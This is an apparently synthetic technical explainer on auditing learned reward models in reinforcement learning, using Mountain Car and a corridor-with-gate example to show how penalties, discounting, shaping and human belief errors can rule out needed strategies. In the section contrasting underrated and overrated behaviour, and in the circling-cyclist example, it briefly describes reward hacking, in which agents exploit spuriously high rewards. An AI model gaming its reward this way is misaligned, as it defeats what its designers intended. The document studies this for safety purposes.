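# Auditing learned reward functions for biases that rule out necessary strategies

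## Reward models, strategies and what an audit looks for

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring in more of it. For many tasks, nobody can write down the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, so researchers train a reward model, usually a neural network, to estimate it from human judgements. Errors in the reward model affect what the agent learns. An especially awkward error can occur when the model scores a behaviour so low that the agent learns to avoid it, although the task requires it. An audit of a reward model is a search for such errors, ideally before anyone uses the trained agent.

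### The Mountain Car task

Mountain Car, a standard test problem, shows the error in a very simple form. A car in a valley between two hills has to reach a flag on the right-hand one. Its engine is too weak to climb the slope directly, so the car must first move away from the goal, as Sutton noted in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*.

Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, the version in a widely used library of test environments, has two state variables, position x (from −1.2 to 0.6) and velocity v (from −0.07 to 0.07). The agent has three actions: accelerate left (a = −1), do nothing (a = 0) and accelerate right (a = 1). At each step the state changes as follows:

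v′ = v + 0.001·a − 0.0025·cos(3x)

x′ = x + v′

The car starts at rest between −0.6 and −0.4, the flag stands at 0.5, and the attempt ends after 200 steps. On the steepest part of the right-hand hill, gravity is two and a half times as strong as the engine. Wherever it starts, a car that holds full throttle to the right gets no further than about −0.15 before rolling back.

The car succeeds by swinging between the hills. It runs up the left one as far as it can, then turns and comes down with enough speed to climb the right one. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the winning rule as accelerating in the direction of travel and picking either direction when the velocity is zero.

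Suppose a learned reward always gives a low score to driving left. Every route to the flag includes some driving left, so every successful attempt collects those low scores, while a car that stays near the bottom of the valley collects none. If the low scores outweigh whatever the reward gives for arriving, the agent scores highest by staying put. More training does not help, because the agent fails more reliably as it gets better at maximising this reward.

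This happens only if leftward motion itself scores low. A penalty on the "accelerate left" action alone would do less harm, because the car could still escape the valley by accelerating right whenever it moves right and coasting whenever it rolls left, gaining height on each swing.

Designers who write rewards by hand know the trap too. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015) includes a bonus for progress to the right among three aids for a Mountain Car learner, and calls it flawed by design, since the car has to go the other way first. (That bonus happens to take a form, potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged.)

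### States, policies and returns

A state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means position and velocity. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt. A policy, such as "accelerate in the direction of travel", is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action.

The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with later rewards counting for less:

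G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. Gymnasium's reward for Mountain Car is −1 for every step until the car reaches the flag. With γ = 1, an attempt that succeeds after 120 steps has a return of −120, and one that fails has a return of −200. With γ = 0.99, the two returns are about −70 and −87. Success still has the higher return, but the gap shrinks from 80 to about 17.

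Discounting deserves attention in any task where the agent must accept an early loss to earn a later reward. A penalty on the early swing to the left counts almost in full, while a bonus for reaching the flag on the 120th step counts for about 30 percent of its nominal size at γ = 0.99 and a few millionths at γ = 0.9. A modest penalty for driving left can therefore outweigh a large bonus at the flag.

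### Fitting a reward model to preferences

People are poor at putting a number on a single moment of behaviour, but they can usually say which of two short clips they prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, describes a training method built on such comparisons. While the agent practises against the current reward model, the system picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour for a person to compare, and adjusts the reward model to fit the comparisons collected so far. On simulated robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward.

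The link between rewards and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. Write R(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards in clip A. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

In clip A from Mountain Car, the car rolls right, and its predicted rewards add up to 1.5. In clip B, it backs up the left hill, and they add up to −0.5. The exponentials of these sums are about 4.48 and 0.61, so the model predicts that a person will choose A with probability 4.48/5.09, or 0.88. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. If the person chooses A, this loss is 0.13, and training changes the model little. If the person chooses B, the loss is 2.13, and training raises the score of clip B relative to clip A.

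The formula uses only the difference between the two totals, so adding 10 to both leaves the prediction at 0.88. Comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues normalize their rewards to an average of zero. This means a fitted reward for driving left can be low only relative to other rewards, such as those for driving right or standing still.

### Noise and bias

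People make occasional mistakes that can favor either option. Christiano and colleagues allow for this by assuming a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, which would lower the 0.88 above to 0.84. Such errors are noise and tend to cancel out with more comparisons.

A systematic bias shifts the reward in the same direction every time, so collecting more answers doesn't remove it. If nine people in ten prefer the clip of the car rolling right, the best-fitting reward gap between the clips is ln 9, or about 2.2, and a thousand more answers in the same proportion only make that estimate more precise. Random and systematic errors also add up differently along a trajectory. If the swing needs 40 steps of driving left, independent random errors of about 0.5 per step would typically put the total off by about 3, while a constant error of −0.5 per step would lower it by 20.

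Human teachers do have systematic biases of this kind. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier findings that people teaching a machine reward it more readily than they punish it. In the study's own experiment, ten volunteers watched an agent learn Mountain Car and judged its latest action with a yes, which added 1 to its reward, or a no, which subtracted 1. The experimenters had explained the solution to all of them beforehand. Without that explanation, a volunteer might well have answered no each time the car drove away from the flag.

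Noise can also do harm. Once a reward model is trained, its error at a given state is fixed, so an agent collects the same error each time it returns to that state. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) trained reward models for Mountain Car on synthetic preferences computed from the true reward. The learned rewards were still noisy, even after they removed as much of the noise as potential shaping could account for. They attribute the remaining noise to errors in the models.

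### Why an agent may fail to use a strategy

Suppose that an agent trained on a learned reward never drives left. There are three possible explanations, and each calls for a different repair.

Under the learned reward, the best attempt that includes the swing to the left may earn less return than some attempt that never reaches the flag. The reward then rules out a necessary strategy. A stronger learning algorithm will not bring the strategy back, so the designer has to change the reward.

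Alternatively, the reward may rank the swing first, but the agent may never discover it during training. Schenke and Wallscheid (2021), in *Improved Exploring Starts by Kernel Density Estimation-Based State-Space Coverage Acceleration*, used a version of Mountain Car with a continuous throttle u between −1 and 1. Its reward is 100 for reaching the goal and −u²/10 for every other step. Full throttle for all 200 steps of an attempt loses at most 20 points, so before discounting the swing beats idling by at least 80 points. But an agent that has never reached the goal has experienced only the penalty for using the engine, and on that evidence its best policy is to switch the engine off. Reaching the goal by chance can take many steps, and one of Sutton's learners had gone 428 without doing so.

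Changing how agents are trained can modestly improve their performance even when the reward stays the same. Schenke and Wallscheid kept the reward and the learning algorithm fixed and changed only how they chose the starting states, favouring regions that the agent had rarely visited. The average score rose from 83.3 to 85.9 percent of the theoretical maximum, and the spread of the middle half of the agents narrowed from 20.8 to 15.4 percentage points.

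The remaining explanation is that the environment makes the strategy impossible. If Gymnasium's version had a wall at −0.6, the car would have no room for a run-up, and by the equations above it could never get past about −0.15 under any policy or reward. A time limit can have the same effect. Gymnasium stops an attempt after 200 steps, whereas *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* allows 2,000, so a slow series of swings that takes 300 steps succeeds only under the longer limit.

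Strictly speaking, only the wrong ranking is a fault of the reward. In practice, the reward can also contribute to failed discovery, because it can rank the strategies correctly and still make the right one hard to find. Jenner and Gleave point out that two rewards with the same optimal policy may differ in how easily an agent learns from them.

### Scoring too low and scoring too high

Researchers have written more about the opposite fault, reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a reward model that gives high scores to something worthless. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) describes how this arises in neural networks. In a small two-room world, the data covered one room well and the other poorly, and the reward model gave spuriously high scores in the poorly covered room. Some agents trained from scratch on this reward earned almost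 no true reward.

Scoring the swing too low amounts to scoring everything else too high, since only differences between rewards matter. But overrating a behaviour is easier to notice than underrating one. An agent goes to whatever the reward overrates and stays there, where anyone watching can see it. In a method like that of Christiano and colleagues, clips of the odd behaviour also appear in the next round of comparisons, and people can mark it down. When the reward underrates a behaviour, the agent avoids it, so clips of it become rare and people get few chances to correct the score. An observer sees a car idling in a valley, which looks much like a car that has not finished learning, so somebody has to look for this fault deliberately.

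### The case for inspecting the reward directly

The usual check on a learned reward is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives two reasons for inspecting the reward model as well.

One reason to read an agent's objective is that it may be simpler than the behaviour that serves it. Michaud and colleagues borrow an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. A visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict any of the turns, but can predict where the car will end up. Michaud and colleagues expect human objectives to be too complicated to write down by hand. But they argue that as agents become more capable, their policies may become much more intricate while their objectives stay about as complex as they were, so the advantage of reading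 the objective should increase.

This is a prediction, and it applies more to objectives than to the networks that approximate them. In Mountain Car the advantage is slight, since the description of a successful policy is about as short as that of the reward. The learned rewards that Jenner and Gleave examined were also much messier than the true rewards. How widely the argument applies therefore depends on whether an auditor can produce a readable picture of the reward model.

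The other, stronger reason is that a trained agent's failure does not show whether the reward was wrong or the training fell short. An agent that avoids the left hill because the reward penalises it looks the same as one that never learned what the hill is good for. Inspecting the reward can distinguish the two. Jenner and Gleave make the same point and add that training an agent in a complex environment takes a lot of compute, and that an agent's success in one environment is little evidence of how the same reward would work under different dynamics. Michaud and colleagues still want to examine trained policies too, because the failures of imperfect training appear only there.

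In a test environment, where researchers know the true reward, they can also measure how far the learned reward departs from it. Outside test environments the true reward is usually unknown, which is why a reward is learned in the first place. Even when this distance can be measured, it is an imperfect guide. Michaud and colleagues found reward models that computed the wrong thing and still trained good agents. An auditor who finds that a reward model scores driving left too low must then work out whether the error is large enough, over a whole trajectory, to rank a failed attempt above every successful one.

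## When a biased reward rules out a strategy

A reward function rules out a necessary strategy only if the best attempt using that strategy earns a lower return than some attempt that fails the task. An auditor therefore can't tell whether a low score for one kind of step rules out the strategy without adding up the rewards for the whole attempt.

When outcomes depend on chance, the agent prefers the policy with the higher average return. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example in which a successful trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes averages 4, so it beats staying parked. If a learned reward scored the crash at −100 instead, the same policy would average −1, and the agent would leave the car parked. An auditor who checked only the scores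 for ordinary driving could find them all correct and miss the error.

Hand-written rewards often get such rankings wrong. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose that when people agree that one trajectory is better than another, the reward should rank them the same way. Most of the published driving rewards they tested failed this check. One reward in their survey penalises lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a vehicle behaving unpredictably.

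### A corridor with a detour

A corridor with seven positions, numbered −3 to 3, is a small enough example to calculate in full. The agent starts at 0 and can move left, move right or stay put. Reaching position 3 gives a reward of 10 and ends the attempt, but a gate just to the right of the start stays shut until the agent has visited −3. The quickest successful route is three moves left and then six moves right. Nothing else earns a reward, so staying put is worth 0.

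Suppose the learned reward gets the goal right but also charges c for each move left. The charges fall on the first three moves and the payment on the ninth, so the detour is worth

G = 10γ⁸ − c(1 + γ + γ²)

At γ = 0.95, the payment is worth 6.63 at the start and the bracket is 2.85, so the detour breaks even at c = 2.33. A competent agent makes the detour if the charge is 2, when it is worth 0.93, but stays where it is if the charge is 2.5, when the detour is worth −0.50. A plot of the reward would look much the same in both cases, with every leftward move scored low.

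The answer also depends on where the agent starts. If it starts at −1 with the gate still shut, it incurs only two charges and reaches the goal one move sooner, so the detour is worth 2.11 at c = 2.5. An agent trained from varied starting positions could therefore learn to reach the goal from −1 but to stay put at 0, which is optimal under its reward.

### Discounting and the length of the detour

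As in Mountain Car, a lower discount factor shrinks the late payment much more than the early charges.

| Discount factor γ | Value of the goal at the start | Charge at which the detour breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 3.33 |
| 0.99 | 9.23 | 3.11 |
| 0.95 | 6.63 | 2.33 |
| 0.9 | 4.30 | 1.59 |
| 0.8 | 1.68 | 0.69 |

A penalty of 1 rules out the detour at γ = 0.8 but not at γ = 0.95. An auditor who has the reward model but doesn't know the discount factor can't tell whether the penalty rules out the detour.

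Distance has a similar effect. If the gate opened only at −10, success would take ten moves left and thirteen right, and at γ = 0.95 the detour would break even at a charge of 0.40. A charge of 1, which was harmless in the short corridor, would then rule out the detour. A reward model that passes an audit in one environment can therefore fail in another where the required behaviour takes longer.

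Muslimani and colleagues therefore judge a reward and a discount factor together. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares how the two rank trajectories with how a person ranks them. When there are no ties, it is the number of pairs of trajectories on which the rankings agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. In a study with 11 practitioners, participants picked rewards that trained good policies 41 percent more often when they saw the coefficient. But the coefficient can miss a ruled-out strategy because it gives every pair of trajectories the same weight. A reward that ranks 19 pairs out of 20 correctly scores 0.9, and the remaining pair may be the one that compares success with standing still.

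### A penalty that cancels out

Now remove the charge and add potential shaping instead. Potential shaping starts from a function Φ, the potential, which gives a number to each state. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Let Φ be three times the position, with Φ = 0 once the attempt has ended. This expresses a preference for being further right, much as a person who did not know about the gate might. At γ = 0.95 the detour collects these extra rewards:

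| Move | Extra reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to −1 | −2.85 | −2.85 |
| −1 to −2 | −2.70 | −2.57 |
| −2 to −3 | −2.55 | −2.30 |
| −3 to −2 | 3.30 | 2.83 |
| −2 to −1 | 3.15 | 2.57 |
| −1 to 0 | 3.00 | 2.32 |
| 0 to 1 | 2.85 | 2.10 |
| 1 to 2 | 2.70 | 1.89 |
| 2 to the goal | −6.00 | −3.98 |

The penalty for each move left is now more than 2.33, the penalty per move that would have made the detour worthless. The three penalties total 7.72, more than the goal is worth at the start. But the last column adds up to zero, apart from rounding, so the detour is still worth 6.63. Staying put is still worth 0, so the agent should still go left.

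The cancellation works for any path. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the sum for an attempt that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The extra rewards add up to

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), with t running from 0 to N − 1

The agent receives a state's potential, multiplied by γᵗ, when it arrives at step t, and loses the same amount when it leaves. These amounts cancel for every state except the first and last. If Φ is zero at the end, the attempt's return changes by −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't influence. The same is true of an attempt that never ends if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, because γᴺΦ(s_N) approaches zero as N grows.

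Unlike shaping, pure penalties don't give back the reward they take away. When the agent turns round at −3, shaping gives it 3.30, 3.15 and 3.00 for the three steps back to the start, whereas the flat penalty gives it nothing.

A bonus without a matching penalty causes the opposite problem. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal but did not penalise riding away. The cyclist rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point. In the corridor, a bonus of 2 for each move right would have a similar effect. At γ = 0.95, pacing between 0 and −1 forever would earn about 19.5, while going straight through the detour to the goal would earn only 15.7.

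### The theorem and its conditions

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general result. For any reward R and any function Φ of the state, adding F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. This holds whatever the dynamics of the environment, which is why Jenner and Gleave could use shaping to simplify a reward before plotting it.

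*Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates the theorem's converse. If F does not have this form, then for some dynamics and some reward R, no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R.

The guarantee holds only under conditions that a learned reward may easily violate. The task must either go on forever or end in an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and which yields no further reward. Klassen adds that if γ = 1, every policy must eventually reach that state.

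The potential must also be zero wherever an attempt stops. Grześ gives an example with two end states, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other with no reward and a potential of 1,000. If these potentials aren't set to zero, the shaped rewards for entering the states are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. In a task with a time limit, any state where time runs out counts as an end state, so the potential must be zero there too.

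The γ in the formula must be the agent's own discount factor. Suppose the corridor's extra rewards were Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with no discounting, so that a move left subtracts 3 and most moves right add 3. The detour would still be worth 5.73 at γ = 0.95, but at γ = 0.8 it would be worth −1.49, and the bonus for progress would rule it out.

The original theorem requires Φ to depend only on the state. Researchers have since tried potentials that also depend on time and on the action. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that one such method, meant to convert any bonus into a form that leaves the optimal policy unchanged, can change that policy.

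An auditor can tell whether a suspicious part of the reward is harmless by computing the return each policy would get from that part alone. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that if every policy gets the same return, adding that part to any reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Otherwise, there is a reward whose optimal policies it would change. In the corridor, the shaping terms alone give every policy a return of 0, so they are harmless. The flat charge alone gives 0 for staying put and less for moving left, so adding it would change the optimal policies for some reward. This test requires separating the suspicious part from the rest of the reward, which is easy only where the true reward is known.

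A term can fail this test without doing harm in the task at hand. A charge of 1 fails, for example, but at γ = 0.95 the short detour is still the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the much wider class of changes that keep the same actions optimal when the dynamics are fixed. Potential shaping is the part of that class that remains safe when the dynamics change. An auditor who cares about one environment therefore has to go back to comparing returns.

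That comparison can also mislead if the trajectories start or end at different points. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of trajectories only if they share the same starting conditions. With the gate already open, an attempt that starts one step from the goal is worth 10, and one that starts at −3 is worth 7.74. Shaping changes each return by minus the potential of its first state, so the returns become 4 and 16.74 and the ranking reverses. Clips that stop partway cause a similar problem. The three moves to the left, shown alone, total −7.72 and look very bad.

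### Harmless shaping can still slow learning

The theorem does not cover how long a learner takes to find the best policy, and here a misleading potential can do real damage.

Many agents keep a running estimate, the Q-value, of the return that follows from each action in each state. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with potential shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose Q-values start at the potential. In the corridor, shaping therefore amounts to an initial guess that position −3 is worth −9 and position 2 is worth 6. Experience corrects this bad guess, but a flat penalty of 2.5 stays in the reward however much experience the agent gathers.

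The correction can be slow. A new learner's estimates reflect the penalty for moving left immediately, but they reflect the offsetting reward only after the learner has received it. Until then, the learner moves left only by accident. If it chooses randomly among three actions on one step in twenty, it will move left on all three steps of a given run about once in 216,000 tries.

The deliberately flawed bonus for progress to the right in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* is a potential of this kind. The Mountain Car learner that received it did significantly better than one without shaping, but levelled off at a higher number of steps per attempt because it kept driving right at the start. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since each run lasted only 100 attempts. The training data came from a car that acted at random, so the potential distorted what the learner concluded from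 the same experience, not only by misdirecting exploration.

A potential that ranks states correctly can still fail if its zero point is wrong. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, added a constant to the potential everywhere except in end states. This adds a fixed amount b to the reward for every ordinary step, and the last step compensates for these additions, so the best policy stays the same. They tested this on a gridworld, a small map of squares, using a potential that gave perfect guidance because it measured the distance to the goal.

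When the learner was rewarded only for reaching the goal, it found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if the shift b matched its initial Q-values. When every step had a reward of −1, some runs got stuck even with a matching b. The shift had added a large reward to the last step of every attempt, even those that ran out of time, and the stuck runs kept returning to squares where time had once run out. In Mountain Car, with speed as the potential, the learner solved the task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1. It did better with b = 1, which cancels the −1 reward per step.

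### Behaviours that no reward can single out

So far the problem has been a particular reward, and a better one was available. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a better one always exists. They considered Markov rewards, which depend on the current state, the action and the next state but not on earlier history. Given a set of acceptable policies, they looked for a reward that makes all of those policies, and no others, optimal.

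For some tasks, no Markov reward makes every acceptable policy optimal and every other policy suboptimal. Suppose an agent has two states and two actions, and must use each action in exactly one state. Two policies are acceptable, and between them they use both actions in each state. If both policies are optimal, each action must be a best choice in each state, so a policy that uses the same action in both states is also optimal. Another example is the instruction "always move the same direction" in a grid where the state is the agent's position. Any of the four directions is acceptable, but no Markov reward ranks those four policies above all the others.

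Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. They also gave an efficient procedure, based on linear programming, that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. In addition, they showed that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, which matters when reusing a reward model.

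The impossible cases above don't justify a reward model that rules out a necessary strategy, because they involve sets of policies. A reward function can easily favour a single policy by assigning 1 to the action that policy chooses in each state and 0 to any other. The only obstacle Abel and colleagues show for a single policy concerns what it would do in a state the agent never reaches.

All this assumes that the state contains what the strategy depends on. In the corridor, the agent must go left from position 0 at first and right from the same position later. No fixed rule based on position alone can do that, but one can if the state also includes whether the gate is open. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that expanding the state in a similar way resolves one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples.

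The same applies to the reward model's inputs. Suppose a designer wants to discourage pointless backtracking after the gate has opened. If the reward model receives only the position, any penalty for moving left applies equally to the three moves that open the gate. The designer then has to include the gate's state in the input or use a reward with memory. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) confirms that reward machines, which track a task's stage, can produce rankings of policies that no Markov reward can.

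## How the bias gets into the reward model

In the corridor example, the penalty for moving left was given. A real reward model learns such a penalty during training, either from people's judgements or from how the fitting procedure turns those judgements into numbers. The right repair depends on the cause. For example, collecting more varied clips may break up an accidental pattern or fill a gap in the training data, but it may not correct a false belief held by the people judging the clips.

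### False beliefs about the environment

A person who thinks the Mountain Car engine can climb the hill directly will see no point in driving left. Standard fitting methods assume that people know how the environment works, so they treat this mistake as a dislike of driving left.

*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether such beliefs change the feedback people give. The 211 participants planned routes for a character called Elfie, who had to cross a grid to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. Some saw a grassy landscape and some an icy one. Half, chosen at random, read that the ground was stable and the cliff edges completely safe, while the others read that the tiles were slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Participants did not see Elfie walk during the games, so they could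 not check whether what they had read was true.

Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a path along an edge, then gave feedback in three games. In one they chose between two routes, in another they dragged points on a route to correct it, and in the third they placed obstacles that forced Elfie to replan. Shaheen and colleagues scored the feedback by how closely the routes matched the best routes for slippery ground rather than those for stable ground.

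They then used mediation analysis to split the instructions' effect into the part that came through perceived danger and the rest. The figures below are in standard deviations.

| Effect | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" instruction on perceived danger | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Perceived danger on caution in feedback | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Instruction on caution, through perceived danger | −0.59 | −0.33 |
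| Instruction on caution, by other paths | −0.48 | −0.66 |

The third row is the product of the first two, and its 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero for both landscapes. The last two rows add up to a total shift of about one standard deviation on each landscape. The effect did not differ detectably between the three games, so switching from comparisons to corrections would probably not remove the bias.

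The effect of the instructions on feedback is well supported, because Shaheen and colleagues assigned the instructions at random. The split between the two paths is less certain. A single question may have measured people's beliefs poorly, and some participants may have just followed what they took to be a hint. The instructions were also much starker than most real misunderstandings, and the study did not train a reward model on the feedback. But if the only route to the cookie ran along a safe edge, feedback from people who thought the edge was slippery would probably lower the learned reward for that route. Shaheen and colleagues point out that watching the agent might not correct these people, because a cautious person may never let the agent try the step that would prove safe.

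Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, fit rewards to ratings from a simulated person who wrongly believed that a robot's "up" and "down" commands were swapped. The robot moved on a small map with a good corner and a bad corner. When it used "up" to head for a good corner at the top, the person took the move for a mistake and gave it a low rating. Two methods that assumed the person's beliefs were correct learned preferences opposite to the true ones. Gong and Zhang's own method, which estimates the person's beliefs along with the reward, recovered the right pattern.

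Gong and Zhang found a similar reversal with real people, who rated a robot fetching coffee in the rain. The robot could stay dry under an umbrella but might then spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a non-humanoid mobile robot. The humanoid's group cared more about the robot getting wet, at 3.67 against 2.83 on a five-point scale. They also thought their robot was more likely to spill the coffee, although the experimenters had made it less likely to. When Gong and Zhang fitted a reward assuming that both groups had correct beliefs, it implied that the humanoid's group cared less about the rain. Each group had only 12 valid participants, so this shows that a reversal can happen, but not how often.

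Different combinations of beliefs and rewards can explain the same ratings, which limits methods that estimate the two together. Someone might give driving left a low rating because they dislike it or because they overestimate the engine's power. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that their method needs prior assumptions to choose between such explanations.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Someone who understands the environment perfectly may still misjudge the agent. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. The cliff road is better only for a skilled driver. People who underestimate the agent may therefore mark down a necessary manoeuvre that takes skill.

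Dandekar and colleagues tested this on three groups of 46 people. One group first watched a simulated car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. All three then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more cautious. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015).

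The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the chance that the person who saw the crash is more cautious than the other is 31 percentage points higher than the chance that they are less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video, and the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The study therefore shows that a short video can shift preferences, but not whether people usually overrate or underrate an agent.

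Dandekar and colleagues also worked out how much such a mistake can cost. Suppose a person misjudges the expected return of one action in one state by δ, compared with the belief that would train the best policy. The trained agent then loses at most

δ / (1 − γ)

The proof assumes that each clip is one step long, that people make no random errors and that the agent obeys every preference.

In the corridor, the loss can reach this limit. At γ = 0.95, going left at once is worth 6.63, and waiting one step first is worth 6.30. Someone who undervalues the move left by just over 0.33 will prefer waiting. An agent that follows this preference waits at every step and never leaves. It loses the full 6.63, which is the gap of 0.33 divided by 1 − γ = 0.05, apart from rounding.

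In a simulation from the same paper, underrating a capable agent did more harm than overrating a clumsy one. The agent had to reach a goal near two cliff squares while making random moves some of the time, and a simulated person labelled its behaviour, assuming a certain rate of random moves. When the agent made no random moves, it averaged 7.92 if the person assumed none and 1.71 if the person assumed 30 percent. When half its moves were random, it averaged −7.36 if the person knew this and −8.45 if the person assumed none. But when 10 percent of its moves were random, the agent did better if the person assumed none than if the person assumed the correct rate.

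Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling people about the agent's known limitations, or showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of comparisons. The second suggestion is risky when the agent has to learn a difficult manoeuvre, because videos from early in training may persuade people that the agent will never learn it.

### Judging decisions, not rewards

The Bradley–Terry fit assumes that people compare the total rewards of two clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that people are more likely to judge how good the agent's decisions were. They measure this with the optimal advantage,

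A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

Here V*(s) is the best return available from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the best return available after taking action a there. The advantage is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. The regret of a clip is the negative of the sum of its advantages.

Suppose every step has a reward of −1, with no discounting. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a person comparing totals would be equally likely to choose either. But the second clip has a regret of 4, because the agent has used two steps and needs two more to get back. If people judge by regret, the formula gives the first clip a 98 percent chance of being chosen.

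When people judge by regret and the fitting procedure assumes that they compare totals, the fitted "reward" is an estimate of the advantage. In the corridor, this does no harm if the person knows about the gate. Every move on the quickest route has an advantage of 0, including the three moves left, while each step of waiting at the start has an advantage of −0.33. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards gets 0 for the detour and −6.63 for waiting forever, so the detour scores higher by the same margin as under the true reward. Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact advantage as the reward always keeps the same policies optimal, because it amounts to potential shaping with V* as the potential.

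The outcome is different if the person thinks the gate is already open. This person thinks the best move from the start is to go right, so pushing against the shut gate scores 0. The three moves to the left score −0.88, −0.84 and −0.79, which makes the detour worth −2.39. Pushing against the gate forever is worth 0, so the reward rules out the detour.

The failure comes from giving a perfect score to a useless action, pushing against the gate. The low scores for moving left are not enough to cause it. Standing still scores −0.45 a step, or −9.03 in all, so if pushing against the gate scored the same, the detour would have the higher total.

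Even when people's beliefs are correct, the fitted advantages are only approximate, and comparisons don't determine their zero point. Suppose every score in the corridor is too high by b. An agent that takes the detour collects the extra b for nine steps, which is worth 7.40b at γ = 0.95. An agent that waits forever collects 20b but loses 6.63 by waiting, so waiting scores higher than the detour once b exceeds 0.53.

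Knox and colleagues show that treating the fitted advantage as a reward is harmless if the highest advantage in every state is 0. Otherwise the result depends on loops, which are sequences of steps that return to the same state. Without discounting, a loop with a positive total reward makes it optimal never to finish. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the attempt, even in a task where it should keep going.

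One experiment compared agents that treated the fitted advantage as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest advantage. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs on small maps, and in 73 of those the loops correctly predicted which would do better. These runs used simulated preferences based on regret with correct beliefs, so they show that the fitting mistake alone is usually mild.

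A simple precaution is to extend the clips past the end of an attempt and fix the reward for those extra steps at 0. In the experiments, this brought the highest value in each state closer to 0, but not exactly to 0. Subtracting the highest value in each state would make it exactly 0, but could change the best policy if people had actually compared total rewards.

Knox and colleagues think this also helps explain why training chat models on human preferences has worked so well. The usual method scores each reply and maximises that score alone, as if the discount factor γ were 0. This is the correct way to use an advantage, though it makes little sense for a reward in a long conversation.

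### Praise given as encouragement

People tend to reward more readily than they punish, which can also create a positive offset. In TAMER, a framework for teaching agents through live feedback, a person watches the agent and presses one key for +1 and another for −1, and a model learns to predict this feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone found that 45 of the 46 people who had taught TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive the Mountain Car gave more positive feedback than negative.

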